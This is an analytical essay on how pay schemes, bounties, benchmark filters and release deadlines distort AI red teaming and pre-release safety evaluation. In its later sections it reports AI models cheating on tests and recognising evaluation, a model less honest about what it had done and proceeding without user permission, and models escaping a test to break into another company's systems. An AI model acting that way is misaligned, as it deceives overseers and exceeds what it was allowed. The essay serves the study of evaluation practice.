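Because human raters are slow and expensive, developers also train models to predict the score a rater would give, and use these automated judges on far more answers than people could read. Random carelessness among raters does fairly little harm to a judge because it has no pattern to learn, but the judge does learn consistent biases. If hurried raters mark down rude answers but miss wrong doses, the judge will learn that rudeness lowers the score and that a wrong dose doesn't. Training a chat model to score well with that judge then doesn't reward it for getting doses right, and a developer who uses the same judge to test the finished model won't see the problem.

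Beck and colleagues warn that errors people accept from an AI can pass into later models in this way, but they didn't measure it, and their participants weren't working against a clock. A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could have the same raters score comparable sets of answers with and without a five-minute limit, train one judge on each set of scores, and compare both judges' scores with those of specialists working without a time limit.

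Some test developers avoid both kinds of judge. Zhou and colleagues score office work with programs that check each requirement, such as whether a document contains what the user asked for and whether the rest of it is undamaged. Fatigue and time limits don't affect the programs. But a language model or a person drafted each program's list of requirements, experts revised it, and people compared the program's verdicts with human ones to find its mistakes. Haste in this work would leave a fault in the test that every later run repeats.

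## Paying for each problem found

A red teamer paid for each finding has little reason to hide a fault in the model, but she gains by reporting one fault several times, exaggerating its severity, or working where faults are easiest to find. This can mislead a developer as badly as hiding faults would. If she submits fifty versions of one trick, the developer may block that trick and assume the rest of the model is sound, although nobody has tested it.

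The 38 exercises with human attackers that Feffer and colleagues reviewed differed widely in their terms. Time limits ran from thirty minutes to two weeks. Feffer and colleagues list 12 exercises as offering money and two as offering some other reward. Participants in a Korean exercise received $38 for a session of less than an hour, while professional security testers received $2,000 for ten hours. Some competitions gave no points for an attack that took too many turns of conversation, so participants gained nothing from slow, patient attacks.

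Some organisers pay only for results. For *SEAS* (2024), a project on making language models safer, online workers wrote attack prompts and earned 2 yuan for each one that passed a reviewer's check. A prompt reached the reviewer if any of three models flagged it as harmful. The former Outlier worker who described two-hour slots that paid nothing unless the AI "broke" faced a harsher rule.

### Repeating an easy attack

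The best evidence that pay leads red teamers to repeat themselves comes from an early exercise at Anthropic, in which 324 American crowdworkers attacked several chat models (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*). Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations. The researchers asked them to be creative, keep to one topic per attack and write a short plan before starting. Some workers filled in attack templates instead of thinking of something new each time, which the researchers attributed to pay incentives.

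These workers earned the same whether or not an attack succeeded, so the templates are evidence about the effects of paying for volume. A bounty should make templates more tempting, because one that works earns a payment each time it is used, but the exercise didn't test that.

About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks. Ganguli and colleagues checked whether these workers had significantly distorted the comparison of the models and found that they hadn't. But a developer who reuses the attacks to test a later model is relying heavily on these workers' habits.

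Repetition also occurs where nobody pays a bounty. One of the practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed said that BeaverTails, a widely used dataset, listed more than 100 harmful actions but that most were rewordings of the same one. Another found prompts in a second dataset, AdvBench, that differed only superficially. Most of the 22 interviewees were academics, and three worked in industry. Researchers commonly judge a method by its attack success rate, the share of attempts that work, and they can raise that rate by repeating a reliable attack, just as a contractor can raise her pay.

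Repetition can be useful. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020) found that crowdworkers succeeded more often later in a session, attributed this to their having learned the particular bot's weaknesses, and recommended conversations long enough for that to happen. Ten variations on an attack can show a developer how far a weakness extends, but an eleventh is padding if it teaches the developer nothing new and still earns the worker money.

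### Split faults and inflated ones

Suppose a red teamer discovers that a model will answer forbidden questions if she presents them as lines in a play. She can report this as one fault with ten examples, or as ten faults. A bounty for each fault pays ten times as much for the second report. This should lead some red teamers to split one fault into several, but nobody appears to have measured how often they do.

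Faults in a language model would be hard to count because they have no natural unit. When ten crashes in an ordinary program come from one bad line of code, an engineer can find the line and show that they are a single fault. Ten bad answers from a model may share a cause or have ten different ones, and the developer often can't tell which until it has tried to correct them. Paying for each prompt, as in *SEAS*, avoids disputes over what counts as one fault but leaves the faults uncounted.

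Severity is easier to dispute. One interviewee in Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study said that successful attacks "aren't always as harmful as they seem". A model asked how to build a bomb may reply with made-up instructions that wouldn't work. A red teamer paid for harmful answers has no reason to check whether the instructions are real, and may not know enough to tell.

People disagree about whether an attack succeeded even when no money depends on it. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers reread 1,000 of the attacks and score, from 0 to 4, how successfully the attacker had made the model say something bad. They measured agreement between the reviewers and the original attacker with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.32, and rose to 0.49 when the scale was reduced to success or failure.

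When people honestly disagree this much, a red teamer can claim a high score without lying. Salesforce's *Red Teaming xGen Text Generation Model for Safety* describes an exercise with prizes and a live leaderboard, in which red teamers reported whether their own attacks had succeeded. Salesforce used these reports to calculate its results. The prizes and leaderboard gave people a reason to overstate their success, though that doesn't show that anyone did. Salesforce also let people take part anonymously, and most of the unconventional attacks came from those who did.

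The organisers of one contest at DEF CON, the hacking conference, made it harder for contestants to exaggerate a flaw's severity by asking for more evidence. According to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*, they added a more difficult tier on the second day. To reach it, a contestant had to find a substantial flaw and collect hundreds of samples to show that the model had a statistically significant tendency to misbehave.

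### Failures and gaps in the record

Suppose two red teamers each submit one successful attack, one found on the second attempt and the other on the two-hundredth. If they submit only the successes, their reports look the same, although the first weakness may be a hundred times easier to trigger. Red teamers paid for each finding gain nothing by writing up their failed attempts.

Software can largely solve the problem of unreported failed attempts by saving every conversation. Ganguli and colleagues did this, so they could report that attackers considered about 35% of their attempts successful. In its job advertisement *AI Safety Red Teamer Part Time*, Claru promises to log every test and treats failed attempts as useful evidence. When red teamers choose what to submit, the incentive is likely to make them leave out failures, but there is a lack of direct evidence that people do this to earn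 more.

Untested areas leave even less of a record than failed attempts. Often the organiser, not the red teamer, has decided what to test. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. One expert on a government project received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the model would produce them. At a social media company, four colleagues divided a list of keywords among themselves and discussed nothing beyond it. People working from such a list can honestly report that the model passed, but their report won't cover any harm the list omits.

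Instructions can change the results even when they leave the attacker free to choose. Feffer and colleagues took instructions from five real exercises for human red teamers and had a language model rewrite them for different kinds of harm, some described broadly and some narrowly. This gave them 45 versions. They gave each version to the same AI attacker, which wrote 100 attacks per version and tried them on five models. After discarding failed runs, they had 20,812 results, which another AI model scored.

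| Instructions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With a definition of the harm | 15.1% |
| Without a definition | 18.7% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |

The effect of naming a harm precisely depended on the model and the harm. On GLM-5.2, one of the better-guarded targets, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions asked for physical harm in general and 5.3% of the time when they gave the example of making ricin, a poison.

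The instructions came from five exercises that differed in whether they included examples or a definition, so another difference between the exercises may explain those results. The attackers were AI systems, and Feffer and colleagues did not vary the time allowed or offer any pay. The experiment therefore can't show how a person responds to a bounty or a deadline.

It does suggest a problem with setting a quota. An attacker needs about 92 attempts to expect 20 successes at a success rate of 21.7%, and about 139 at 14.4%. If people respond to instructions even somewhat as the AI attackers did, a manager who sets the same quota for two teams may reward one of them for having received better instructions.

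### Contracted red teams

Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025) report in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* that crowdworkers are usually paid per task, while other red teamers work through outsourcing firms. There is little public information about whether those firms set quotas for findings or count them in performance reviews. Gillespie and colleagues note that outside researchers get few chances to study commercial red teams and that companies have little reason to disclose how they work. They add that it is unclear how many of the problems red teamers find are ever fixed.

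In its advertising, the vendor Claru describes sessions of three to four hours, with most testers doing three to five a week, and a weekly meeting where the safety team reviews the top findings. Such a meeting could easily become an informal performance review in which a tester who worked carefully all week but found no problems has nothing to present.

The interviews by Ren and colleagues contain much clearer evidence of pressure in the other direction. Two of their interviewees worked for firms that tested other companies' systems. One recalled that on the fifth day of testing his boss "subtly hinted" that they should let the defending team win, to avoid trouble later. The other tested weather-prediction software. His team invented weather disasters and found a way to pause the sensors that fed the system. Leaders, who he said "were furious," ordered the team to stop.

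Eleven interviewees said that red teaming began only after the software had been built, when a serious finding could require expensive rework. Red teams were also small. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side.

These accounts are recollections, and they describe people who were discouraged from finding more faults, not people who falsified results. The weather team's leaders knew what it had found. Still, the accounts show why a bounty may not be enough. If the boss who wants the defenders to win also decides which findings qualify for payment, he can reject the most embarrassing ones, and the red teamer will learn to look for other faults.

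### Questions that models get wrong

Benchmark builders pay for failures too. They want questions that current models can't answer, so they test submitted questions on several models and keep the ones the models fail. This filter keeps hard questions, but it also keeps questions with wrong answer keys, because models can fail those too.

Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, and 50 of them (5%) have a wrong answer key. Models solve 80% of the other 950 and never give the answer in a wrong key, so they fail 190 questions with correct keys and all 50 with wrong ones. The filter keeps these 240 questions, which raises the share with wrong keys from 5% to about 21%.

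If *e* is the share of submissions with a wrong key and *s* the share of sound questions that models solve, the share of wrong keys among the failures is

*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *s*)).

The problem grows as models improve. If the same 5% of questions have wrong keys, those questions make up about 10% of the failures when models solve half the sound questions, and 51% when models solve 95% of them. The true figure will be lower if models share some of the contributors' misconceptions and so match a few of the wrong keys, and higher if a prize tempts people to submit unchecked questions.

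Humanity's Last Exam is the best-known test built this way. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a data company, collected extremely difficult questions from specialists in many subjects (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). A question went forward only if leading models failed it. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

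Other specialists then reviewed the questions the models had failed to answer correctly. The organisers told them they needn't fully verify an answer's reasoning if doing so would take more than five minutes. Few people can check a research-level chemistry answer that fast. A reviewer who followed the rule and approved a wrong answer had missed a defect rather than concealed one, and the organisers had accepted that risk when they wrote the rule.

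In July 2025 FutureHouse, a laboratory that builds AI systems for scientific research, published *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*. Using one of its own literature-searching systems and human experts, the laboratory estimated that published research directly contradicted 29% of the answers to text-only questions in those subjects. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the answer key gave oganesson. Physicists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, each lasting a tiny fraction of a second, and the element may not be a gas. A model would certainly get this question wrong, but the question measures little knowledge of chemistry.

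The exam's organisers responded with their own review, which estimated that experts disagreed with the answer key on about 18% of questions in biology, chemistry and health. The two figures measure slightly different things, since an expert can reject an answer that no published paper contradicts, or accept one that a paper does contradict. On either estimate, a model that knew all the right answers would score well below full marks in these subjects. The organisers had already invited the public to report errors and had cut the exam to 2,500 questions. They later introduced a version that they could keep revising.

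Neither estimate measures how many of the errors the prizes caused. The arithmetic above shows that the filter could produce errors on this scale even if contributors were honest and usually right. No one has shown that people knowingly submitted wrong keys to win money.

An older experiment helps separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the filter. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, paid crowdworkers $0.75 to write five questions about a short passage and mark the answers in it. They randomly assigned some workers to earn another $0.15 for each question that a model got wrong, which could double their pay, and others to write questions with no model to beat. The bonus depended only on whether the model's answer disagreed with the worker's, so a worker could earn it by marking a wrong answer as well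 as by writing a clever question.

The researchers then trained new models on three equally large sets of questions and tested the models on ordinary questions. A model called BERT got 48.6% exactly right after training on questions from workers with no model to beat. It got 46.4% after training on a random selection of questions from the workers who could earn the bonus, and 34.5% after training on only the questions that had fooled the model. Two other models showed the same pattern. Most of the drop came from keeping only the questions that fooled the model, rather than from asking workers to try to fool it.

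The reason may be how unusual the questions are, rather than wrong answers. Training on questions that fool a model may be poor preparation for ordinary ones. Kaushik and colleagues also had other workers check about a fifth of the questions, and discarded everything a worker had written if at least 20% of that worker's checked questions were faulty.

It is safer to delay the bonus until someone has confirmed the answer. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), workers earned the bonus only if their example fooled the model and then passed a check of its label, and at least three people labelled each example. Such checks have to be accurate. In the earlier batch, checkers would have to catch 40 of the 50 wrong keys, without rejecting any sound questions, to bring the share of wrong keys back down to 5%.

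### When reports overwhelm the reviewers

Every bounty depends on somebody reading the submissions. The programmers who maintain curl, a free program that a vast number of devices use to transfer data, paid for reports of security flaws from 2019 until the end of January 2026. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, explained in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that they stopped because poor reports, many written with AI, were wearing out his small team. More than 15% of reports had once described a real flaw, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did, so the team was reading more than 20 reports for each real flaw. Stenberg hoped that ending the payments would remove the reason to send in rubbish.

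The curl reports concerned ordinary software, but AI red teaming has the same bottleneck. One of Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' interviewees had helped run a competition that produced more than two million chats, far too many for people to read. Automated judges can review them instead, but this introduces a new weakness. Another interviewee described a simple judge that searched for harmful words and often missed harmful chats or flagged harmless ones. If payment depends on such a judge, red teamers will probably learn which words trigger it.

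Overloaded reviewers are under throughput pressure too. When 19 reports in 20 are worthless, a tired reviewer may dismiss the valid one after a glance and record a real defect as a false alarm.

Organisers may narrow a contest to make submissions easier to judge. At DEF CON, the judges had trouble grading samples in languages such as Japanese and Korean, so the organisers required submissions in English. That left contestants with no reason to look for faults in other languages, where the same model can behave differently. An interviewee in a study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues had asked a model whether using a phone for a long time would harm his eyesight. In English it sarcastically predicted blindness, while in Chinese it told him not to worry.

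### Findings, severity or coverage

An organiser can pay for each finding, pay more for serious findings, or pay for documented coverage, meaning a record that someone has tested each agreed area. An invented example shows how differently these reward the same ten hours. The red teamer could spend them on any of the following:

- She submits 60 versions of one easy attack, at ten minutes each.
- She makes two five-hour searches for a serious fault, in different areas, each with an even chance of success.
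- She spends 75 minutes on each of eight areas and finds two minor faults on average.

| What the organiser pays | 60 versions | Two long searches | Eight areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 for each finding | $1,200 | $20 | $40 |
| $20 if minor, $500 if serious | $1,200 | $500 | $40 |
| The same, but nothing for repeats | $20 | $500 | $40 |
| $75 for each area tested | $75 | $150 | $600 |

A flat rate per finding makes long searches almost worthless to the tester. The reward for a serious fault would have to exceed $1,200 before she gave up the easy attack, so raising it to $500 isn't enough. Refusing to pay for repeats works much better, but it gives people a reason to argue over what counts as a repeat and what counts as "serious".

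A ban on repeats can also leave known attacks untested. A manager told one of Ren and colleagues' interviewees to use his imagination, because the engineers would already have fixed any attack described online. The team would therefore have missed any that the engineers had not fixed.

Paying for coverage ensures that unpromising areas get tested, but only as thoroughly as the definition of coverage requires. Toloka's *We red-teamed an AI agent in 4 hours*, a vendor's sales page, offers a test of eight categories for $720, with at least three attempts in each. Suppose a weakness appears in one attempt out of ten. Three independent attempts would have only a 27% chance of revealing it, and a 95% chance would require 29. A report could accurately list the category as tested after either 3 or 29 attempts, so it should give the number.

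Someone who earns $75 per area regardless of what she finds also has a reason to try only safe prompts, or to log attempts she never made. Saving the conversations automatically would expose the invented attempts, but a reviewer would still have to read some of the real ones to see whether she had tried to find problems.

The organiser could combine the last two rows of the table, paying $75 for each area and a bonus for each new, confirmed finding. The 60 versions would then earn the red teamer $95, the two long searches $650 and the eight areas $640. Because the deep search and the broad one would pay almost the same, she could choose between them based on where she thinks the faults are. An outside tester might still want legal protection before starting either. The organiser would also have to pay someone to confirm the findings, and give that person more than five minutes for the hard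 ones.

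## Evaluators facing a release date

An evaluator on a salary loses no pay when she stops to write up a fault. She may still run short of time, because the developer has chosen a release date and wants her results before it. Suppose she has ten working days for tests that need twenty. The shortage can affect her work in four ways:

- She runs fewer tests.
- She starts early, on a version of the model that the developer is still changing.
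- She reports what she found and states openly what she couldn't establish.
- She softens a worrying conclusion or leaves it out.

An evaluator who cuts tests or uses an early version may miss a dangerous ability, but she isn't concealing anything as long as her report is clear about what she did. It would be concealment to write as though she had run tests that she skipped.

### Fewer tests

The most detailed account of a rushed evaluation concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. Two months later, The Washington Post (reprinted in the Sun Journal) cited three people who said that some of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressed to hurry. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. The team was using a new procedure for catastrophic risks, and the company's leaders had already set the launch date. Before testing began, OpenAI had already invited staff to a launch party.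 Testers fitted the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees.

A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which was responsible for the tests, agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" but told the newspaper that a week was enough to complete the work. His team had begun dry runs a few weeks before the launch and had evaluators in several cities ready to start as soon as the model arrived, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and promised more time in future.

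Both accounts describe haste but no hidden result. Even the employees who complained had expected the model to pass. The team had agreed with senior managers that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that it had already tested. That plan made a bad result easier to report, since it would have changed which version OpenAI launched without cancelling the launch. The team had also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises the leadership, that it would have little time to analyze them.

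OpenAI's statement that outside red teamers had several months with GPT-4o is consistent with this account. The red teamers were probing successive versions during training, while the single week was for the catastrophic-risk tests.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days for their evaluations (Investing.com, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). GPT-4 had undergone six months of testing before its release in 2023. One current tester called the change "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). The Financial Times also carried an account that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. An evaluation lasting a few days could have missed them.

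However, the people who tested GPT-4 were working out what to look for. Once somebody has found a dangerous ability in one model, evaluators can test for it in the next model on their first day. A short test is therefore riskiest when a model can do something nobody has thought to check for.

OpenAI also seems to have skipped, for its newer models, a kind of test it had committed to, which checks whether specially adapted models could help someone make a biological weapon. Such testing requires custom data, extra training and outside experts. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relays the newspaper's finding that OpenAI had done it only with older, less capable models. The safety report for a newer model, o3-mini, gave such a result only for GPT-4o. A careful reader could see which model OpenAI had tested, so this is evidence of fewer tests,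 not of concealment.

OpenAI replied that automated testing had made it more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. AI News reported that OpenAI was expanding its automated evaluations because it was updating its models more often, and that experts would continue to examine some questions in depth.

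This reply is more convincing when the new model is similar to the last one. Suppose a new evaluation takes 20 working days: five to design, three to debug, seven to run and five to analyse. If automation makes it run ten times faster, the total falls only to 13.7 days. But if the next model is similar, the evaluators can also reuse the design and the debugged software, and the total falls to 5.7 days. A week may therefore be enough to evaluate a modest update but far too short for a model with new abilities.

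Analysis may also be getting slower. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat in tests and learn to recognise when someone is evaluating them. Evaluators then have to work out whether a good result reflects how the model would behave outside the test. In July 2026 Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting days instead of weeks, and that they often shared a single connection to the model with capped usage.

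A cap on test runs can matter as much as a deadline. Suppose a connection allows 1,000 test runs a day and four groups share it equally for five days. Each group gets 1,250 runs, which gives it a 71% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs. That chance would rise to 99% if a group had sole use of the connection for the five days, or if all four shared it for 20 days.

More time wouldn't remove every obstacle. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a harder cybersecurity test from serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

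### Tests on an earlier version

A developer can give evaluators more time by letting them test a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through development. METR received a checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before the model's release. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff told the Financial Times that testing checkpoints instead of the final model was bad practice. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released.

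Test results from an earlier checkpoint may or may not apply to the final version of a model. If the developer has changed only the tone of the answers since then, the results of a chemical knowledge test should still hold. But further training might have made the model better at long tasks, and the earlier results would then understate what it can do. An evaluator can't tell which has happened unless the developer describes the changes or lets her repeat some tests on the final version.

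METR and OpenAI both disclosed that METR had tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, so nobody concealed anything by using it. If OpenAI had known that later training had greatly improved the model and had presented METR's scores as those of the released version, OpenAI would have been concealing the difference, even though METR's report was honest.

### Limits stated openly

Evaluators who run out of time have often said so. When METR tested OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview in September 2024, the models did no better than the best public model it had evaluated, but METR added that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities", meaning that the models might be more capable than its tests had shown.

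METR also acknowledged in April 2025 that it had tested o3 and o4-mini "in a relatively short time" and with only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. METR expected that more effort would produce higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. It also warned that testing a model's abilities before release isn't enough by itself to manage the risks.

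In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected the available figures on access from system cards and evaluators' reports, with Claude's help, and checked only some of the entries by hand. The list omits models whose developers disclosed no figure.

| Model and release date | Outside evaluator | Time reported |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
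| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
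| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These windows are short, but they don't get steadily shorter. METR had longer with o3 than with either of the OpenAI models above it in the table. The Financial Times described testers getting only days for o3, so different groups evidently had different amounts of time. Some of the figures also count days of access while others count days of work, and an evaluator with a week of access may spend only part of it testing.

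Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, decided not to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it lacked the evidence for a conclusion. It received a first checkpoint on January 24, 2026 and a second two days later, and it expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop. Anthropic released the model on February 5. Anthropic published Apollo's decision in the model's system card, where readers could see that Apollo had not approved the model.

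Stating an evaluation's limits openly is useful only if the people who decide on the release learn of them. OpenAI states in the system card for o3 and o4-mini that its Safety Advisory Group judged both models to be below the "High" threshold in all three risk categories it tracks. That judgement and METR's caution can both be honest, since they rest on different tests. But a manager who reads only "below High" won't learn that METR, an outside evaluator, expected higher scores with more effort. Leaving this warning out of a summary to save space would misinform the manager by accident, but leaving it out because it might delay the launch would be concealment.

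### Conclusions softened or withheld

None of these accounts describes an evaluator who reached a worrying conclusion and then softened it to meet a release date. The public evidence that deadlines lead to concealment in AI evaluation is limited to motives and circumstances.

Outside evaluators rely on developers to give them access voluntarily, and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side", Chan told Axios. He thought that this dependence led to short windows and limited access. An evaluator who fears losing access to the next model has a reason to soften her criticism, whether or not the developer also pays her. Chan didn't say that anyone had done so, and METR published complaints about its time with o3 and still got access to the developer's next model.

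OpenAI has also released products before publishing their safety reports. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* notes that the company launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, in February 2025 before publishing the tool's safety report. The public didn't have the safety results at launch, but the people who approved it may have. The order of the dates doesn't show whether anyone delayed the report to conceal its contents.

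Former employees' criticisms are also mostly about haste. Jan Leike, who had helped lead a safety team at OpenAI, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a former research engineer, described safety work that was "rushed and not very solid" because of a shipping date. He had left in February, so he was describing work before the GPT-4o evaluation.

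The lack of direct evidence is only mildly reassuring. In June 2024 several current and former OpenAI employees asked AI companies to waive confidentiality agreements so that workers could warn the public about risks. The three people who spoke to The Washington Post wanted anonymity because they feared retaliation. An employee who had watched a manager remove a finding would have had at least as much reason to fear retaliation.

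Drafts could provide better evidence than interviews. If an evaluator's early and final reports differed on the same test, with no new runs or corrections in between, an investigator would have good reason to ask who wanted the change. METR shared preliminary results on GPT-5 on August 1, 2025, six days before the release, but there is no sign that this happened with GPT-5.

### Bad results that delayed a product

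In 2026 OpenAI twice held back a model because of its own test results. In August, Astra did well enough in preliminary evaluations that OpenAI could not rule out "Critical" ability in cybersecurity. A model at that level could attack well-defended systems without detailed instructions, according to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. OpenAI delayed the release while it strengthened its security, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

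OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its largest planned training run would remain on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models behaved as intended.

METR finished evaluating o1-preview on September 9, 2024 but could not set an upper bound on the model's abilities, and OpenAI released it three days later. With Astra, OpenAI treated the inability to rule out a danger as a reason to wait. OpenAI may have been right both times, because the two models posed very different risks and METR had found o1-preview no more capable than public models. Still, evaluators have more reason to report uncertainty if they have seen it delay a release.

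At the end of September, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It had been aiming for an October launch, but researchers raised concerns during internal testing (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). The model was better than its predecessors at finishing hard tasks without help, but it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it more often went ahead without asking the user's permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

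This is the clearest case of evaluators bringing bad news shortly before a launch and managers acting on it. It also shows why a good result for one version may not hold for the next, even when the next is more capable. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had tightened its requirements for training, testing and release.

The decision came in unusual circumstances, though. In July OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI made the announcement about GPT-6.1 Astra a day before AI executives were to meet President Trump, while companies were under new pressure to answer for misuse of their models. In the earlier model of a rater's choice, a hidden defect had become more likely to come out and would do more damage if it did. Zeff calls such a cancellation rare, and the public would be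 much less likely to hear about a finding that a manager had quietly removed than about a cancelled release. The case therefore shows that an honest report can stop a release at OpenAI, but we can't tell from it how often that happens.

### Twenty working days

One remedy is to guarantee evaluators a minimum period. Developers that sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most advanced general-purpose AI models, commit to giving evaluators enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most of the serious risks it covers and most testing methods. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, also describes 20 business days as often necessary for substantially new systems.

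The Code's figure is a guideline, not a fixed minimum. Signatories must normally also bring in independent evaluators and give them adequate time, unless the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed a full assessment, or they searched early and found nobody qualified. The Code is voluntary, as Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI published its governance framework in May 2026 partly to explain how its practices align with the Code.

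Most of the windows in the table are much shorter than the suggested period. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, less than a sixth of that period. METR came closest. It received GPT-5 on July 10, 2025, 20 working days before the release, although its evaluation took only three weeks. A developer that gave outside evaluators a short window may still have complied with the Code, because its own team may have had longer or an exemption may have applied.

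The Code also says that evaluators should have enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and enough engineering help to find bugs that make a model look less capable than it is. A count of days leaves these resources out. As in the example of the shared connection, four groups with 20 days may each get no more done than a single group with five.

A common minimum could also reduce pressure from competitors, because a developer that waits 20 days has less to lose if its rivals must wait too. According to AI News, OpenAI's policy in 2025 allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

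The period may still be too short to reveal new dangers, and longer than small updates need. If it really took two months to discover some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities, a four-week evaluation could have ended before anyone saw them. A small correction to an existing model may need only a few days of repeated tests, and waiting longer would leave people using the faulty version. Setting the period according to how much the model has changed would avoid both problems, but it would give developers a reason to describe a large change as a small one.

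### When the public already knows the date

Suppose a developer announces a launch 30 working days ahead, expecting to finish the model in ten days and leave 20 for testing. Training overruns by eight days, so the evaluators have 12. Certification at Daihatsu lost time in the same way. A binding 20-day minimum would delay the launch by eight days, provided that the testing period starts when evaluators receive something close to the final model. If the period can also start with an early checkpoint, the developer can satisfy the rule and keep its launch date by handing one over sooner.

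A minimum period does less to protect an unwelcome conclusion. If a fault takes *F* days to fix and retest, and *T* days remain before the launch, reporting it delays the launch by *F* − *T* days, or not at all if *T* is larger. If *F* is ten days, a fault that an evaluator reports on day 3 of a 20-day period causes no delay, but the same fault reported on day 18 delays the launch by eight days. Analysis comes at the end of an evaluation, so many of the important conclusions are likely to come when reporting them would cause the longest delays. If the public knows the launch date, a delay also embarrasses the company.

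Restarting the full period after every correction would make this worse. A two-day fix would then put the release at least 22 days away, and managers would have a strong reason to hope nobody found a fault. Repeating only the tests the correction might have affected would be safer in practice, even though it sounds less strict.

Keeping the date private until the results are in would spare the company the embarrassment of a public delay, but managers, partners and staff may still be counting on an internal date. A tested fallback, like the one OpenAI prepared for GPT-4o, helps even when the date is public, because the company still has something to launch. Evaluators and managers can also agree in writing, before testing, which results will stop the release. A manager who wants to launch anyway then has to break that rule, which is harder than persuading an evaluator that her result is borderline.

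### Testing during training

Some evaluators want outside testing to begin much earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argued after the Hugging Face breach that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests. Even a perfect evaluation just before launch would come too late to prevent that harm.

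In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Several senior managers would review each document, and any one could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) ("OpenAI proposes safety guidelines for frontier AI training"). A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious safety alert in time.

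OpenAI conducts further reviews when a model moves from research to employee use, and again before public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) ("OpenAI sets out three stages of safety measures for AI in development") explains that employees' use of a model helps the company decide whether to release it. Before employees get a model, OpenAI replays records of earlier programming work to see how the model behaves. Outside testers also examine its most capable models before public release.

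Earlier testing should ease the pressure. Evaluators can design and debug their tests before the final weeks, which would remove eight days of work from the end in the 20-day example. Developers also have more time to fix whatever the evaluators find. A fault that takes ten days to correct can't be fixed in time if it is found a week before launch, but it is a fairly ordinary problem three months earlier.

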